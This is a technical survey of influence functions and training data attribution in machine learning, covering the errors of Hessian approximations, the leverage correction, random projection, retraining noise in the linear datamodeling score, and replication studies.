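Replacing the Hessian with a simpler matrix causes errors that more data would not remove. Influence functions also leave out how removing training examples changes the Hessian, which biases the scores even when the Hessian is exact. Random projection, the usual way to compress gradients, adds bias, and it also adds noise because each random draw gives different scores.

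### What each approximation discards

The Hessian is the sum of the Gauss-Newton matrix G and a remainder R. R averages the second derivatives of the network's outputs, weighted by the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) describes when dropping R is harmless. R is negligible if that gradient is close to zero for every training example. This is a stronger condition than being at a minimum, where the examples' gradients only have to average to zero. R is also small in very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with the weights. With rectified units, R is zero within each layer but can be nonzero between layers.

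The next step, the block-diagonal approximation, drops all interactions between layers. A two-weight chain with output w₁w₂x shows the effect of both steps. Suppose both weights and every input equal 1, the loss is half the squared error, and training stopped early, so the predictions are too high by 0.2 on average.

| Matrix | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
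| Hessian | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 and −0.2 |
| Gauss-Newton | 1 | 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Block-diagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 |

The Gauss-Newton matrix omits the Hessian's negative curvature. Its block-diagonal form also assigns positive curvature to the flat direction, along which one weight grows as the other shrinks. With damping of 0.1, this reduces the inverse along that direction from 10 to 0.9.

K-FAC then simplifies each layer's block. For a single weight, the Gauss-Newton curvature is the average of a²s², where a is the incoming activation and s is the gradient at the layer's output. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a² by the average of s². If a and s each equal 2 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, K-FAC gives 4. The true value is 8 if they are nonzero on the same examples and 0 if they are never nonzero together. EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues give the right value in both cases, but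 EK-FAC does not correct errors in the eigenvectors.

Researchers accept these errors because the approximations take far less computation. For a network with a fixed number of equally wide layers, Wang and colleagues, who developed ASTRA, estimate that EK-FAC's decomposition takes roughly N^1.5 operations, where N is the number of weights, compared with N^3 for an exact one. With a million weights, that is about 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹⁸.

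### Which step costs the most attribution quality?

Hong and colleagues measured how much error each step adds, using networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. The networks used smooth tanh units so that R would not vanish within layers. To compute the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 models on each, or 5,000 models per setting. Instead of damping, they discarded eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value.

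More accurate matrices generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian did best or tied with the Gauss-Newton matrix, followed by the block-diagonal form, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows how much of the drop in LDS from the Hessian to K-FAC comes from each of the four steps.

| Layers, width and training | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | To block-diagonal | To EK-FAC | To K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
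| 8 layers, width 16, 10 epochs | 72% | 13% | −2% | 18% |
| 8 layers, width 16, 100 epochs | 19% | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| 8 layers, width 16, 1,000 epochs | 5% | 47% | 9% | 39% |
| 4 layers, width 16, 100 epochs | 40% | 25% | 12% | 24% |
| 1 layer, width 16, 100 epochs | 12% | 9% | 34% | 46% |
| 1 layer, width 32, 100 epochs | 12% | 47% | 10% | 31% |
| 1 layer, width 64, 100 epochs | 19% | 25% | 21% | 35% |
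| 1 layer, width 128, 100 epochs | 14% | 43% | 10% | 32% |

The step that adds the most error changes during training. Early on, it is dropping R, which fits the theory, because the predictions are still far from the labels. By 1,000 epochs, dropping R adds little error, and dropping the interactions between layers adds the most. Those interactions have weakened slightly by then, but their share of the error is larger because the other errors have shrunk. The gaps between all the methods have also narrowed.

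The paper describes the 72 percent as percentage points, but each row adds up to 100 apart from rounding, so the figures are shares of a total that varies between rows. The abstract also attributes most of the loss in influence quality to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues, but in the table the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for at most 46 percent.

Hong and colleagues also measured the error in the inverse itself. They applied each approximate inverse to a training gradient, multiplied the result by the exact Hessian, and measured how far it was from the original gradient. The step to K-FAC was usually the largest source of this error, contributing 35 to 70 percent. At 10 epochs, dropping R contributed only 3.5 percent of the error but 72 percent of the loss in LDS. A small numerical error in the inverse can therefore cause most of the loss in LDS if it falls in directions that strongly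 affect the scores.

Depth has a clearer effect than width. As networks went from one layer to eight, the interactions between layers grew strongly and K-FAC's eigenvectors aligned less well with the true ones. Going from 16 to 32 units wide raised the share of the block-diagonal step from 9 to 47 percent, but it then fell to 25 and rose to 43. The paper gives no uncertainty for these shares, though such jumps suggest that it is considerable. The results may also change with damping, which makes the approximate inverses more alike, and with architectures other than small fully connected networks. Granziol and Juarev found large block-diagonal errors in language models, which at least suggests that the problem does not disappear with scale.

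### Why influence functions underestimate removals

Influence functions have another systematic error, even with the exact Hessian. The formula uses the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, but removing an example also removes its contribution to that curvature. The remaining loss is flatter, so the weights move further than the formula predicts. A Newton step corrects for this by using the Hessian of the remaining examples. It is exact for linear regression with squared loss and usually very accurate for logistic regression.

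Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, use a simple relation between the two. For linear and logistic regression, removing one example gives

Newton step = influence estimate / (1 − h)

Here h is the example's leverage, which is its share of the total curvature along its input direction, measured relative to the Hessian. In logistic regression, h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x, where p is the predicted probability and H is summed, not averaged, over the examples. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, so the influence estimate is always too small. In the two-weight model, A and B each contribute half of the curvature along w₁, so A's leverage is 1/2. The correction doubles A's predicted effect from −0.25 to −0.50, which is the actual effect.

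The problem grows with dimension because, without regularisation, the leverages add up to the number of weights d, so their average over n training examples is d/n. One of Rubinstein and Hopkins's data sets has 40,000 film reviews, fitted with a model of 512 weights, so the typical correction is about 1 percent. Another has 4,137 emails, fitted with 3,294 weights. If all the emails had equal leverage and there were no regularisation, the influence estimates would be about five times too small.

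If all examples had the same leverage, every score would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would not change. This explains why influence functions often rank the effects of removing examples well while badly underestimating their size. Unequal leverages can change the ranking. An example with an influence of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5 has a corrected effect of 1.6, while one with an influence of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1 has a corrected effect of 1.1, so the first moves ahead of the second.

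Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on logistic regressions that classified images, emails and sounds from features computed by fixed methods, mostly pretrained networks. They removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training examples, either at random or in related groups, and added up the corrected scores of the removed examples. These sums were usually close to the results of retraining, but less accurate for the sounds. The uncorrected scores were typically too small, and for a classifier of cats and dogs they also ranked the removed groups in the wrong order.

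A later analysis by the same researchers, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, works out how the errors scale for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. When k random examples leave the training set, the typical errors, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are

Newton step compared with retraining: kd/n²

influence function compared with Newton step: (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n²

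The second divided by the first is √(k/d) + √(d/k). With 512 weights, this ratio is about 23 for one removal and 2 for 512 removals. The Newton step is therefore much more accurate when the weights far outnumber the removed examples. It also takes much more computation, since each set of removals needs a new inverse.

The leverage correction corrects the term that grows fastest with d. The other term arises because removing k random examples lowers the total curvature by a fraction of about k/n, and multiplying the scores by n/(n − k) corrects for this. In simulations with 65,536 examples and 512 weights, applying both corrections was much more accurate than applying the leverage correction alone, especially for large removals. The proof requires d and k to be far below √n, which is 256 here, so the corrections also worked somewhat outside the range the proof covers.

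Much of this underestimation would not affect the LDS. A typical LDS test removes half of the training set, so the second correction would be a factor of 2. That factor is the same for every subset of equal size, so it does not change a rank correlation.

These results cover convex losses. For a neural network, the analysis can show that the retraining loss has a local minimum near the Newton step, but not that training would reach that minimum.

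### Why projection can ruin an inverse

Large models have gradients too long to store for every training example, so many methods compress them with a random matrix P. It has one column per weight and m rows, with m much smaller than the number of weights. If F is the Gauss-Newton matrix or the empirical Fisher, the projected influence score is

(Pg)ᵀ (PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Pg′)

where g is a training gradient and g′ is a test gradient.

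Papers often justify this with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection approximately preserves the distances between n vectors if m is of order log(n)/ε², where ε is the allowed relative error. For 5,000 gradients and an error of 10 percent, m is about 850, up to a constant factor. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that influence scores depend on a matrix inverse rather than on distances, and projection changes the matrix that the method inverts.

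For example, suppose that in the two-weight model P has a single row whose two entries are randomly 1 or −1. Changing the sign of the whole row has no effect, so there are two distinct, equally likely cases.

| | Influence of A | Influence of C |
|---|---|---|
| Without projection | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| P = (1, 1) | −0.47 | −0.06 |
| P = (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two projections | −0.24 | −0.03 |

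The exact inverse multiplies the steep direction by 0.5 and the flat one by 8. With P = (1, 1), both directions share one coordinate with a curvature of 2.125, so both are multiplied by about 0.47 and C loses almost all of its influence. The scores are noisy across draws, but their average still ranks A above C, so averaging over more projections would not correct the ranking.

If P had two rows, any invertible P would give the exact undamped scores, no matter how badly it distorted distances, because its distortions of the gradients and the curvature would cancel.

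Hu and colleagues prove the general version of this result. For gradients in the space where F has curvature, undamped scores are exact if the projection P maps no direction in that space to zero, which requires m to be at least the rank of F. If m is smaller, P maps some direction in that space to zero, so no guarantee on relative error can hold for every pair of gradients. In a network with more weights than examples, the rank is often close to the number of examples, so m has to grow with the training set.

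### Effective dimension

Damping relaxes this requirement. Where the curvature is far below λ, the damped inverse is close to 1/λ whether or not the projection preserves the curvature accurately. Hu and colleagues show that the required size then depends on the effective dimension,

d_λ = Σ μ/(μ + λ)

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues of F. An eigenvalue far above λ counts as almost one dimension, and one far below λ counts as almost none. The table works this out for a matrix with 1,110 nonzero eigenvalues.

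| Eigenvalue μ | Number of eigenvalues | Contribution at λ = 0.1 | Contribution at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 500.0 |
| Total | 1,110 | 69.8 | 609.0 |

Reducing the damping λ by a factor of 100 makes the effective dimension d_λ about nine times larger. A projection size of order d_λ/ε² is enough for an error of ε, and some matrices require a size of that order when the projection is Gaussian.

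The same sum explains why Rubinstein and Hopkins found influence functions accurate under strong regularisation. Penalising the size of the weights reduces the sum of the leverages from d to the effective dimension, so each example has less leverage.

The guarantee is weak for flat directions because it bounds the error relative to undamped influence. If a training gradient and a test gradient both have length 1 and lie along a direction with a curvature of 0.001, then with λ = 0.1 the damped score is about 10 and the undamped score is 1,000. An ε of 0.1 therefore allows an error of 100, ten times the damped score. This matters because flat directions contained useful information in the experiments with ASTRA.

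Tests on two digit classifiers and a small image network, each with 5,000 training examples, supported the theory. The error began to fall once m was about as large as d_λ. But a low projection error does not guarantee good attribution, because the strong damping that makes a low error easy to achieve also removes curvature information. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first using a large projection to choose λ by its LDS, then setting m to between 10 and 100 times d_λ. In the example with λ = 0.1, this would mean 698 to 6,980 dimensions. The upper figure is more than six times the rank, so damping does not always make a small projection adequate.

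### Leakage from directions without curvature

A test gradient can have a component along which F has no curvature. If F is the empirical Fisher, this component is perpendicular to every training gradient, so its true contribution to every influence score is zero. Projection makes the component overlap slightly with the training gradients by chance, which adds error to the scores. Hu and colleagues call this leakage.

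Suppose F has a curvature of 1 along one direction, v₁, and none elsewhere. The training gradient is v₁, and the test gradient is v₁ + 10v₂, where v₂ is perpendicular to v₁. The true undamped score is 1. After projection to 100 dimensions, the inner product of v₁ and v₂ is typically about ±0.1. The leakage from v₂ into the score then has a magnitude of about 10 × 0.1 = 1, as large as the true score. With 10,000 dimensions, it would be about 0.1.

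Leakage has the same effect as a spurious direction. The projected matrix has one curved direction, Pv₁, and a projected test gradient's overlap with it equals the original gradient's overlap with PᵀPv₁ in the full weight space. PᵀPv₁ is v₁ plus a random mixture of every other direction. With a million weights and 100 projected dimensions, only about 0.01 percent of its squared length lies along v₁. The projected score is therefore computed as if PᵀPv₁ were a curved direction, even though nearly all of it lies where the target matrix is flat.

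In this example, leakage is equally likely to be positive or negative, so averaging over independent projections would reduce it. Leakage is mainly a risk in models where most of a test gradient lies outside the span of the training gradients used to compute F, as it did with Yao and colleagues' 32-example Fisher.

Damping gives less protection against leakage. Hu and colleagues prove a leakage bound that requires m to grow with the full rank of F, even when λ is positive, and that gets worse as λ shrinks. In their experiments, leakage fell quickly as m increased, so the bound may be loose.

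### Compressing stored gradients

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) attributed the outputs of a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights to 232,585 training sequences. They compared their method with LoGRA, which treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and shrinks its two sides with separate random projections. This saves memory, but under Hu and colleagues' guarantee, halving the error takes 16 times as many dimensions, compared with 4 times for an ordinary projection.

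LoRIF also uses two-sided projections, but stores each projected gradient as a product of two thin matrices. The gradient's rank is the number of columns in each thin matrix. LoRIF also keeps only the leading directions of the curvature matrix.

| Method | Reduction of each side | Rank of stored gradients | Curvature directions kept per layer | LDS | Gradient storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 32 times | full | all | 0.137 | 36 GiB |
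| LoGRA | 16 times | full | all | 0.214 | 144 GiB |
| LoGRA | 8 times | full | all | 0.312 | 575 GiB |
| LoRIF | 4 times | 1 | 4,096 | 0.207 | 17 GiB |
| LoRIF, gradients uncompressed | 4 times | full | 4,096 | 0.353 | 2,298 GiB |
| LoRIF | 4 times | 32 | 16,384 | 0.343 | 511 GiB |
| LoRIF, gradients uncompressed | 4 times | full | 16,384 | 0.388 | 2,298 GiB |

EK-FAC, which does not project the gradients, scored 0.394 but took 20 hours to answer a batch of queries that the other methods answered in minutes or less. Shrinking LoGRA's projection cut its LDS by more than half. Rank-1 storage also lowered the LDS, from 0.353 to 0.207. This is unsurprising, since a single pair of columns captures only 30 to 38 percent of a projected gradient's squared length in this model. The drop was much smaller at rank 32.

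The error from keeping fewer curvature directions is less clear. Keeping 4,096 instead of 16,384 lowered the LDS from 0.388 to 0.353, but LoRIF sets its damping from the eigenvalues it keeps, so this change also increased the damping.

For the same storage, a large projection with crudely stored gradients did better than a small projection with exact ones. LoRIF's rank-1 version nearly matched LoGRA's 0.214 with about a ninth of the storage. Crude gradients are still a poor substitute for accurate ones when there is enough storage for either.

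## How noisy is the retraining used to check influence scores?

Retraining is the usual way to check influence scores, but random differences between training runs make the results noisy. These differences can completely hide the effect of removing a single example, and in one common image benchmark they lower the linear datamodeling score (LDS) by almost a quarter.

### One example against the random seed

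A measured leave-one-out effect includes the chance difference between two training runs as well as the effect of the missing example. Suppose an output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one example changes its average by 0.001. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 0.14, or 140 times the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it.

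Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise on two small data sets, one with 150 training images of three handwritten digits and the other with 500 CIFAR-10 training images. For each training image, they trained a small convolutional network ten times with it and ten times without it, keeping the last five checkpoints of each run. They then tested, for every pair of training and test images, whether the training image's average effect on the test image differed from zero. The table gives the mean p-value over all pairs. A low value means that the effects were large relative to the noise.

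| Data and source of randomness | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence functions | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, starting weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Digits, batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, starting weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

Varying the starting weights added more noise than varying the batch order. Retraining was also noisier for larger models. When only the batch order varied, the mean p-value for retraining on the digits was 0.025 for the two-layer network and 0.786 for a fine-tuned vision transformer.

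The p-values are more useful for comparing conditions than for reading as literal probabilities. If no image had any effect, p-values from a valid test would average 0.5, but these average 0.692, so the test is miscalibrated. Nguyen and colleagues' formula also treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 checkpoints with 50 others as independent, which should make the p-values too low rather than too high.

The cosine between gradients was far more stable than the retraining effects it was supposed to predict, which Nguyen and colleagues call overconfidence. A score can be reproducible but inaccurate, as with the 32-example Fisher matrix in Yao and colleagues' study.

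In the digit experiment with varying starting weights, no method's average score correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the methods approximates retraining well. But a leave-one-out effect averaged over ten sets of starting weights can still be mostly noise, and in that case even a perfect method would correlate poorly with it.

### Influence on a distribution of models

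Training is random, so the same data set can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of models trained with it and the distribution trained without it. This difference can be measured as the change in the average output (mean influence), the change in the output's variance (variance influence), or the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of outputs (Wasserstein influence).

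These measures can disagree about which examples matter. In a small regression problem, removing one point moved the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. When random training subsets of digit images were ranked by mean influence and by variance influence, the top tenths of the two rankings had only 11 percent of their subsets in common.

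The LDS compares predictions with average outputs, so it tests only mean influence. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues scored methods on variance influence, influence functions and every other method except unrolled differentiation did poorly.

Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of down-weighting an example through every step of training. For a single weight with constant curvature μ, an example with gradient g and a learning rate η, the accumulated effect r changes at each step by

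r ← (1 − ημ) r + ηg

Each step adds ηg to r and removes a fraction ημ of its current value. The two changes cancel when r = g/μ, which is the influence formula. LiSSA uses the same update, but at the final weights instead of along the training path.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this result for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. If training converges to a local minimum, the unrolled effect converges to the influence formula at that minimum, apart from a component along exactly flat directions. The loss doesn't have to be convex or have a single minimum. A researcher can therefore shift a trained model's weights by the influence estimate and treat the result as an approximate sample from the models that training without the example would produce. Averaging the resulting changes in output over models trained with different seeds estimates the mean influence.

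The proof still needs strong assumptions. The learning rate must shrink at a suitable rate over unlimited training, and the example's gradient must have no component along flat directions, where r would grow without limit. The nonzero eigenvalues must also stay above a positive lower bound, but those measured in large networks cluster near zero. In a small regression network, the correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached about 90 percent late in training. This supports the theorem but is weak evidence about large models that stop training early.

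In the same regression problem, leave-one-out predictions from unrolled differentiation had a correlation close to zero with the outputs of individual retrained models. Averaging the actual and predicted outputs over more seeds raised the correlation, which approached 90 percent with hundreds of seeds. The method had predicted the effects well, but noise in single runs had hidden this.

### One particular model

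Researchers often want to explain the model they have rather than the average of models they might have trained. *MAGIC* (2025) does this by holding all the randomness fixed and predicting how that specific model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data. Averaging perfect predictions of this kind over many seeds would give the mean influence, but even an exact mean would not show what happened in one run. A low LDS is therefore weak evidence against a method meant for a single model.

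The choice of run can change a study's conclusions. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) looks for the sampled responses that taught a model a behaviour during reinforcement learning, using three runs with identical settings. After controlling for fluency, the size of a response's gradient identified the relevant responses better than chance in one run, its direction did in another, and both did in the third. Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation because the model generates its own training data, so a small early change can alter what it trains on later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that the definition of influence should include this effect on later data.

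### How much retraining noise lowers the LDS

The LDS is less noisy than leave-one-out retraining because each subset leaves out many examples at once. Suppose each of the 50,000 examples in the earlier illustration raises or lowers the output by 0.001, and these effects add up. The average output then varies across random halves of the data with a standard deviation of about 0.11, slightly more than the 0.1 caused by the seed.

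The retraining noise-to-signal ratio κ is the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset. It is 0.8 in this example. It is 10,000 for leave-one-out retraining, where the signal is the variation among single-example effects.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out what this noise does to the measured score. If a study averages R retrainings for each subset, then

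measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + κ/R)

The seeds are independent of the attribution scores, so the noise leaves the covariance between predictions and outputs unchanged on average. But it multiplies the variance of the outputs by 1 + κ/R, and a correlation divides by the square root of that variance, so the noise biases the correlation toward zero. Using more subsets does not remove this bias.

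Vary and colleagues estimated κ from three large collections of retrained models, each model trained on a random half of the data. They trained ResNet-9 from scratch on CIFAR-10, 40 times on each of 300 subsets. They also fine-tuned pretrained BERT on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and pretrained GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned each of these language models 20 times on each of 400 subsets. The table gives the formula's result for the median κ in each setting.

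| Setting | Median κ | Correlation kept with 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 48% | 61% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 96% | 98% | more than 99% |

For a typical CIFAR-10 output, the choice of training subset explains only about 23 percent of the variance between single runs, and the seed explains the rest. The results may differ between settings partly because the language models always started from the same pretrained weights, which removes most of the kind of variation that Nguyen and colleagues found to be largest. The settings also differ in many other ways, so these values of κ may not carry over to other models or data.

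### Correcting the score

The correction needs at least two retrainings per subset, because the variance between runs on the same subset is used to estimate the noise. Dividing this variance by R, the number of retrainings per subset, and subtracting the result from the variance of the subset averages gives the variance due to the data. For example, suppose a study trains with two seeds on each subset, runs on the same subset have a variance of 3.4, and the subset averages have a variance of 2.7. The variance due to the data is then 2.7 − 3.4/2 = 1.0, and a measured correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0) = 0.49.

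The formula applies to ordinary correlations, but the LDS uses rank correlations. Vary and colleagues convert between them by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian. Across 220 combinations of data, method and number of models, the average error of this conversion stayed below 0.006.

Correcting for noise also makes better use of a fixed number of retrainings. Without the correction, a study must choose between more seeds, which reduce the bias, and more subsets, which reduce the sampling error. Under Vary and colleagues' bounds, halving the total error takes about eight times as many retrainings with plain averaging but only four times with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the two-seed correction removed much of the bias that remained even after averaging 20 seeds.

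The headline saving is for a different target, the five-seed LDS, including its bias. Many published studies average five seeds, and researchers may want a comparable score for a new study. Vary and colleagues could reproduce the five-seed LDS from two seeds per subset, with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings at the same accuracy.

### Noise in the attribution scores

Attribution scores are also random because they depend on which trained model supplies the gradients and, in some methods, on random projections or sampled labels. If c is the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores, averaging them over E models gives about 1/√(1 + c/E) times the correlation that a perfect average would give. This helps explain why averaging over several models raised the LDS of ASTRA and EK-FAC.

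Vary and colleagues estimate c from the differences between a few sets of scores, then use it to forecast the LDS of a larger ensemble. If c is 1 and two models give an LDS of 0.40, the forecast for 20 models is 0.48, and adding more models would never raise it above about 0.49. In their tests, the forecasts, most of which used two models, came within 0.008 of the measured values.

Studies should treat retraining noise and noise in the attribution scores differently when they report results. Retraining noise comes from the test, so removing it makes the evaluation fairer. Noise in the attribution scores affects anyone who uses them, so a researcher with scores from one model should not quote the LDS predicted for scores averaged over 20 models. Averaging also changes what is estimated, giving mean influence across models instead of influence in one particular model.

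### The bias from too few subsets

A rank correlation computed from a small number M of subsets is also slightly too close to zero on average. The bias is 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where ρ is the true rank correlation and τ is Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement that is usually smaller. If ρ is 0.40 and the data are Gaussian, τ is about 0.27, and the expected score is about 0.32 with 4 subsets and 0.396 with 100.

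This bias therefore cannot explain low scores in studies with 50 or more subsets. It matters mainly for cheaper evaluations, and an exact correction is available:

corrected score = [(M + 1) × measured ρ − 3 × measured τ] / (M − 2)

With this correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it for TRAK on CIFAR-10, and 4 subsets gave a typical error of 3.2 percent. But the test averaged 40 retrainings for each subset, so 4 subsets required 160 trained models. It also averaged the score over 2,000 test images, which greatly reduced the random error. A study with only a few test examples would gain less.

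### A leave-one-out test with 2,550 models

Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, needed 2,550 training runs for a careful leave-one-out test. They took 1,024 training sequences from WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia text, and chose 50 at random for removal before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one GPT-2 model on all the sequences and 50 more models, each with a different one of the 50 sequences missing.

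The runs were paired to reduce the noise. For each seed, all 51 models had the same starting weights and batches, except that the batch containing the removed sequence had seven sequences instead of eight. Pairing leaves the average effect unchanged but cancels the chance variation that the two runs share. If the outputs of paired runs had a correlation of 0.9, for example, a study would need only a tenth as many seeds for the same precision as it would with independent runs.

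Li and colleagues averaged the measured effects and the attribution scores over the 50 seeds. They then computed the rank correlation between the two across the 50 removals, for each of 487 test sequences.

| Method | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

Both methods clearly predict something about the effects of removing single examples. However, the intervals are too narrow because they reflect only the choice of test sequences. Another 50 removals or 50 seeds could give different correlations. The averages probably still contain some retraining noise, so the true correlations may be higher. One could use the variation between seeds to estimate κ and correct the score.

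The small training set made the test easier because each sequence was about 0.1 percent of the data. In the full collection of 232,585 sequences, its share would be 227 times smaller. For that collection, Li and colleagues removed whole groups of highly ranked sequences and retrained with three seeds. With ten test sequences, they could not distinguish LoRIF from LoGRA after removing 128 training sequences, but when they removed a quarter of the data, removing the sequences LoRIF ranked highest did slightly more damage.

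### Which low scores can noise explain?

Leave-one-out tests with one or a few seeds are the least reliable evidence against influence functions, and some early negative results for neural networks came from them. At a κ of 10,000, even a perfect method's expected correlation with the retraining results would be only 0.01 with one seed and 0.10 with 100 seeds. Tests that restart from the trained weights avoid much of the noise, but they measure a more local effect than full retraining does.

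LDS values from a few seeds can also be much too low when the networks train from scratch. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a five-seed score of 0.46 would correspond to about 0.60 without retraining noise. The same correction barely changes the results for fine-tuned language models. Vary and colleagues report a five-seed LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC with GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and dividing by the 96 percent in the table raises it only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall from a perfect score must have another cause. Hong and colleagues averaged 50 models per subset when they compared Hessian approximations, so noise should have lowered their scores by only about 3 percent even if κ was as high as on CIFAR-10.

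When a study tests several methods on the same retrained models, retraining noise lowers all their scores by roughly the same factor, so it also cannot explain large gaps between them. In Li and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment, which used five seeds, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.394, the dot product of projected gradients 0.058 and the similarity of hidden states 0.010. EK-FAC's true correlation cannot exceed 1, so if κ is similar across test examples, noise can have lowered the scores by at most a factor of about 2.5. Even with the largest possible correction, the score for hidden states would be below 0.03.

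The correction multiplies the measured correlation, so a method with no signal still scores zero on average, but any chance correlation is multiplied too. If the true score is zero but a small set of subsets happens to give 0.05, a correction factor of 2 turns that 0.05 into 0.10. Averaging over test examples only partly prevents this because the examples all share the same retrained models.

The correction is least reliable where noise is greatest, because it then divides by a small and uncertain estimate of the signal. If that estimate is zero or negative, Vary and colleagues' basic algorithm returns a score of zero. In their experiments, they instead limited the correction to a factor of 2. Neither rule can make up for the missing retrainings in a leave-one-out test with a κ of 10,000.

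## What did replications of influence-function studies find?

In published tests of influence functions on neural networks, correlations between the predicted and actual effects of removing a training example range from above 0.9 to below zero. Differences in the retraining method, the kinds of examples removed and the choice of test points explain much of this variation.

### The 2017 validation

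The correlation of 0.86 that Koh and Liang reported for their network of 2,616 weights came from a test on one misclassified image. Because repeated retraining took a lot of computation, they used only a tenth of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Training beyond the original 500,000 steps lowered the loss from 0.14 to 0.12. They removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and trained for another 30,000 steps each time.

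Restarting from the trained weights made agreement easier to find, and so did choosing the most influential images and a misclassified image. The most influential images have the largest effects, which stand out best from noise. A misclassified image has a high loss and usually a large gradient.

Koh and Liang also found that influence functions considerably overestimated the effects of removals for support vector machines. These models use the hinge loss, which consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it is undefined. When Koh and Liang calculated the scores with a smoothed version of the loss, their correlation with the actual effects was 0.95. The original scores were wrong because the curvature was poorly defined, so a larger sample would not have helped.

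### Tests on larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the result extended to other networks. They began with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers with four measurements each, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between influence scores and the results of retraining was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse.

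Noise in the curvature estimate was not the main cause. When Basu and colleagues replaced the exact inverse with a stochastic solver, the correlation fell only slightly, though it fell more in deeper networks.

They then tested larger image classifiers. For each classifier, they took the test image with the highest loss and another with a median loss, removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, and retrained briefly from the trained weights. The table gives the rank correlations.

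| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
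| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 removals. If the true correlation were zero, estimates from 40 removals would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so many differences between neighbouring rows could be chance, but the fall from 0.87 to 0.22 on MNIST is too large for that. The effect of weight decay is less consistent than the Iris result suggests, since VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations on CIFAR-10 without it.

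The correlations also depended on which test and training images were chosen. For the small convolutional network, they ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. They were much lower when Basu and colleagues removed training images from around the 30th percentile of influence instead of the top.

Retraining noise would cause such a drop even if the scores were perfect. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the true effects have a standard deviation of 1, perfect scores would have a correlation of 0.89 with the measurements. The correlation would fall to 0.37 if the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.2, as they might among unremarkable images.

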